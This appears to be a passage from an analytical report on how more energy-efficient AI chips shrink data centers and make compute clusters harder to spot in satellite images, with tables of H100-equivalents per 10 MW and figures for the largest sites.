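The effect of density depends on how much support space each megawatt needs. Density alone would shrink the building by 22% at 250 square meters per megawatt, the low end of the range for real sites, and by 12% at 600, the high end. Efficiency would shrink it by 74% in either case.

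Efficiency gains can let a site's compute grow much faster than its power, as projected for Google's site in Omaha. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. At 79 MW per building, an observer would see three buildings become five while compute grew 4.5-fold. If the observer assumed that compute grew in proportion to power, they would expect only about 332,000 H100-equivalents.

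### When a smaller site is harder to recognize

Individual machines don't get smaller when a cluster does. A 36-fan chiller is 17 meters long in both builds of the running example, so an analyst needs the same image resolution to identify it. The DGX H100 build would need about 60 to 75 of these chillers, and the Vera Rubin build about 14 to 21. Even the smaller plant could cool about 450,000 square meters of offices, yet it would stand beside a building of only about 18,000 square meters. An analyst looking at the right image would have little trouble noticing something unusual.

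The difference matters more in a wide search, where the analyst doesn't know which image to look at. The Federation of American Scientists restricted its research to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW because their large footprint makes them easier to see in public images. It warns that smaller ones might be in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual signs. The DGX H100 build is above this range, at 145 MW of IT power, the GB200 build is within it, and the Vera Rubin build is below it. The Federation used the range to decide which sites to study and didn't test it as a detection limit, but the Vera Rubin build is smaller than the sites its method was designed for. The cluster's power fell because the chips became more efficient, since denser racks alone would have left it at 145 MW.

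### How much compute fits in 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW is the smallest size at which anyone has published evidence of reliable detection by satellite. They equate it with 10,000 H100-equivalents, at 1 kW each. A DGX H100 server draws up to 1.3 kW per GPU, which lowers the number to about 7,800, or 6,900 after allowing 14% for networking and storage. So 10 MW can power roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s.

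The following figures are new calculations from vendors' data, not published estimates of a detection limit. They assume 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity and full use of the available power.

| Hardware and source of the power figure | H100-equivalents in 10 MW |
|---|---|
| DGX H100, 40.8 kW per rack plus 14% | 6,900 |
| GB200, 132 kW per rack plus 14% | 12,100 |
| Vera Rubin, Supermicro's 5 MW unit | 20,400 |
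| Vera Rubin, 227 kW per rack plus 14% | 24,600 |
| Vera Rubin, 190 kW per rack plus 14% | 29,400 |
| Vera Rubin, Siemens' design | 31,600 |
| Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 100 MW plan | 35,400 |

The lowest Vera Rubin figure comes from Supermicro, whose 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs probably covers the whole facility, including cooling. The highest comes from NVIDIA, whose plan relies on power management to fit 40,000 GPUs into 100 MW. Siemens gives about 103 MW of IT load for 32 "scalable units", or 36,864 GPUs if each unit has 1,152, like Supermicro's. But the Siemens facility needs 136 MW in total for 100 MW of IT load, so 10 MW of total power would support only about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

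A site at the 10 MW limit can therefore supply about 20,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents with Vera Rubin hardware, or two to five times as many as with H100s. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic would get only about 9,000 to 16,000.

The limit may be lower than 10 MW, because the classifier behind it missed no site larger than 3.2 MW and its sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. If the true limit were 3.2 MW, a Vera Rubin site of that size would supply 6,500 to 11,000 H100-equivalents, about what Koopmanschap and Barten associated with 10 MW. If better evidence on small sites confirmed a lower limit, that could offset the efficiency gains of one or two chip generations. All of these estimates would be weaker if operators deliberately hid their sites.

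This shift affects some proposed treaties more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit clusters above a fixed speed. Anthony Aguirre's proposal sets the limit at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents if the limit refers to 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size needs about 73 MW of IT power with H100s and 14 to 25 MW with Vera Rubin, so it remains above 10 MW. Andrea Miotti and colleagues set their limit at a tenth of that. A cluster at their limit needs about 7 MW with H100s but only 1.4 to 2.5 MW with Vera Rubin, a size at which satellite images are much less useful.

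Hardware will continue to become more energy efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain at roughly 40% a year, which would double the compute that 10 MW can power about every two years. At that rate, the compute in the running example, which draws 34 to 41 MW, would need only 10 MW around 2030. At the 1.6x a year that Scher and Thiergart cite, this would happen about a year earlier.

### Two predictions about denser hardware

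Epoch AI expects designs without obvious outdoor cooling, such as Amazon's standard buildings, to become less viable as power density rises, which would make clusters easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hardware progress to make clusters harder to spot, because the same compute will fit into smaller facilities.

The two predictions are compatible because they concern different changes. Epoch AI's prediction is about watts per rack, which determine whether air alone can cool the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten's is mostly about compute per watt, which determines how large a facility has to be. A future cluster could therefore have less cooling equipment, even if that equipment is easier to recognize.

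The largest data center in operation doesn't yet support Epoch AI's prediction. Amazon built the site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, and it has 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes its cooling as direct and air-based but lists the type as "Unknown". Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, so it could keep using air when NVIDIA's largest systems required liquid. How long it can continue depends on how dense its future racks are.

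Unusual cooling makes a gigawatt campus harder to measure, but not hard to find. Epoch AI dated the start of operations in the first seven buildings at New Carlisle from the fact that their roofs had been complete for over five months, which is weaker evidence than turning fans or water vapor. But a gigawatt campus is large enough to notice without visible fans, and even a smaller site with this kind of cooling would usually have rows of backup generators.

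### Large cooling plants beside small buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW cluster is suspicious because its cooling towers are too large for the building beside them, which covers about 2,000 square meters. Denser racks increase this mismatch because they shrink the building but not the cooling plant. Schneider Electric's Reference Design 100 has 1.6 to 1.8 kW of cooling capacity per square meter of overall space, and Reference Design 109 has about 2.6 kW. An ordinary office needs roughly 0.1 kW per square meter. Greater efficiency shrinks both the building and the cooling plant, so the ratio of cooling capacity to floor space stays about the same.

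Koopmanschap and Barten's building is unusually compact, with 5 kW of IT power per square meter, compared with 2.1 in Reference Design 109 and 2.3 at Abilene. A 10 MW cluster with the same proportions as Reference Design 109 would cover about 4,750 square meters. Its ratio of cooling to floor area would be less than half that of Koopmanschap and Barten's building, but still about 26 times that of an office.

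Their argument also depends on the type of cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, tall arrays of cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents was at the top of that range when built with H100s, but with Vera Rubin it needs only about 3 to 5 MW. Its owner would be more likely to choose air-cooled chillers, and would need only two large ones and a spare. An observer would then have no distinctive towers to look for and would have to rely on the size of the chillers relative to the building.

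For clusters near 1 MW, comparing cooling to floor area stops being useful in practice. The ratio could be just as high, but the evidence would be a single chiller beside a building of perhaps 500 square meters. Many ordinary buildings have similar chillers, so an analyst would have to measure both the chiller and the building at a huge number of sites. If the cluster occupied part of a larger building, the whole building's ratio could look normal. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges might also have a lot of cooling for their size and cause false alarms.

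Even confirmed data centers are far more numerous at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of at most 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so the number above 1 MW must lie in between. A 1 MW cluster would supply 2,000 to 3,500 H100-equivalents with Vera Rubin hardware, compared with 700 to 1,000 with H100s.

### The largest sites are still growing

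More efficient chips let a smaller cluster supply the same compute, but frontier companies keep buying more compute. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Compute has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold. The ratio of 1.4 matches the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency.

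Epoch AI studied leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that each year their performance grew 2.5-fold and their power requirements doubled. Owners used the efficiency gain to get more compute and increased their power use as well.

Buildings would stay the same size only if floor power density also rose 2.3-fold a year. It has risen only two- to threefold in about nine years, from about 1 kW of IT power per square meter in Schneider Electric's 2016 design for a large internet company to 2.3–3.3 kW at Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin.

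The IT power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and a later Epoch AI summary, which also gives compute figures.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

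In September 2024, Colossus 1 held the record with 100,000 H100s and 139 MW in one former factory. Abilene now has about six times as much power in eight buildings, which have a total floor area of about 370,000 square meters. xAI's three converted buildings average 80,000 square meters, so Abilene probably has four or five times the floor area of the Colossus 1 factory.

Colossus 2's compute has also grown quickly, roughly quadrupling since October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 280,000 H100-equivalents that month, which fits Elon Musk's statement, quoted by TechSpot, that 110,000 GB200 GPUs were operating there.

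New Carlisle has the most power of these sites but only the third most compute, because its chips do less computation per watt. An observer who ranked the sites by their cooling plants and substations could easily get their order by compute wrong. Epoch AI has presumably revised its estimate for Meta's Prometheus. Its table of records lists Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but its later list of the top five omits the site, even though fifth place has only 637,000.

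Campuses are also covering more land. New Carlisle occupies 1,200 acres (about 490 hectares), according to OODA Loop's summary of a *New York Times* article. When the site had 910 MW, Epoch AI reported bare, cleared land for 14 more buildings. Epoch AI projects that the finished site will have 1,925 MW of IT power.

Even larger campuses are under construction. Epoch AI (2025) expected the largest to soon cover a fifth of the area of Manhattan, or about 1,200 hectares. The Federation of American Scientists cites Meta's announcement that its Hyperion campus in Louisiana would cover almost as much land as Manhattan, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's figure is probably the safer guide, because a company's announcement may include land it never develops.

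As the largest sites grow, the frontier becomes easier to watch, but a cluster of fixed size doesn't become easier to find. The largest cluster in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size today would have about a tenth of Colossus 2's compute and could run on less than 5% of its power.
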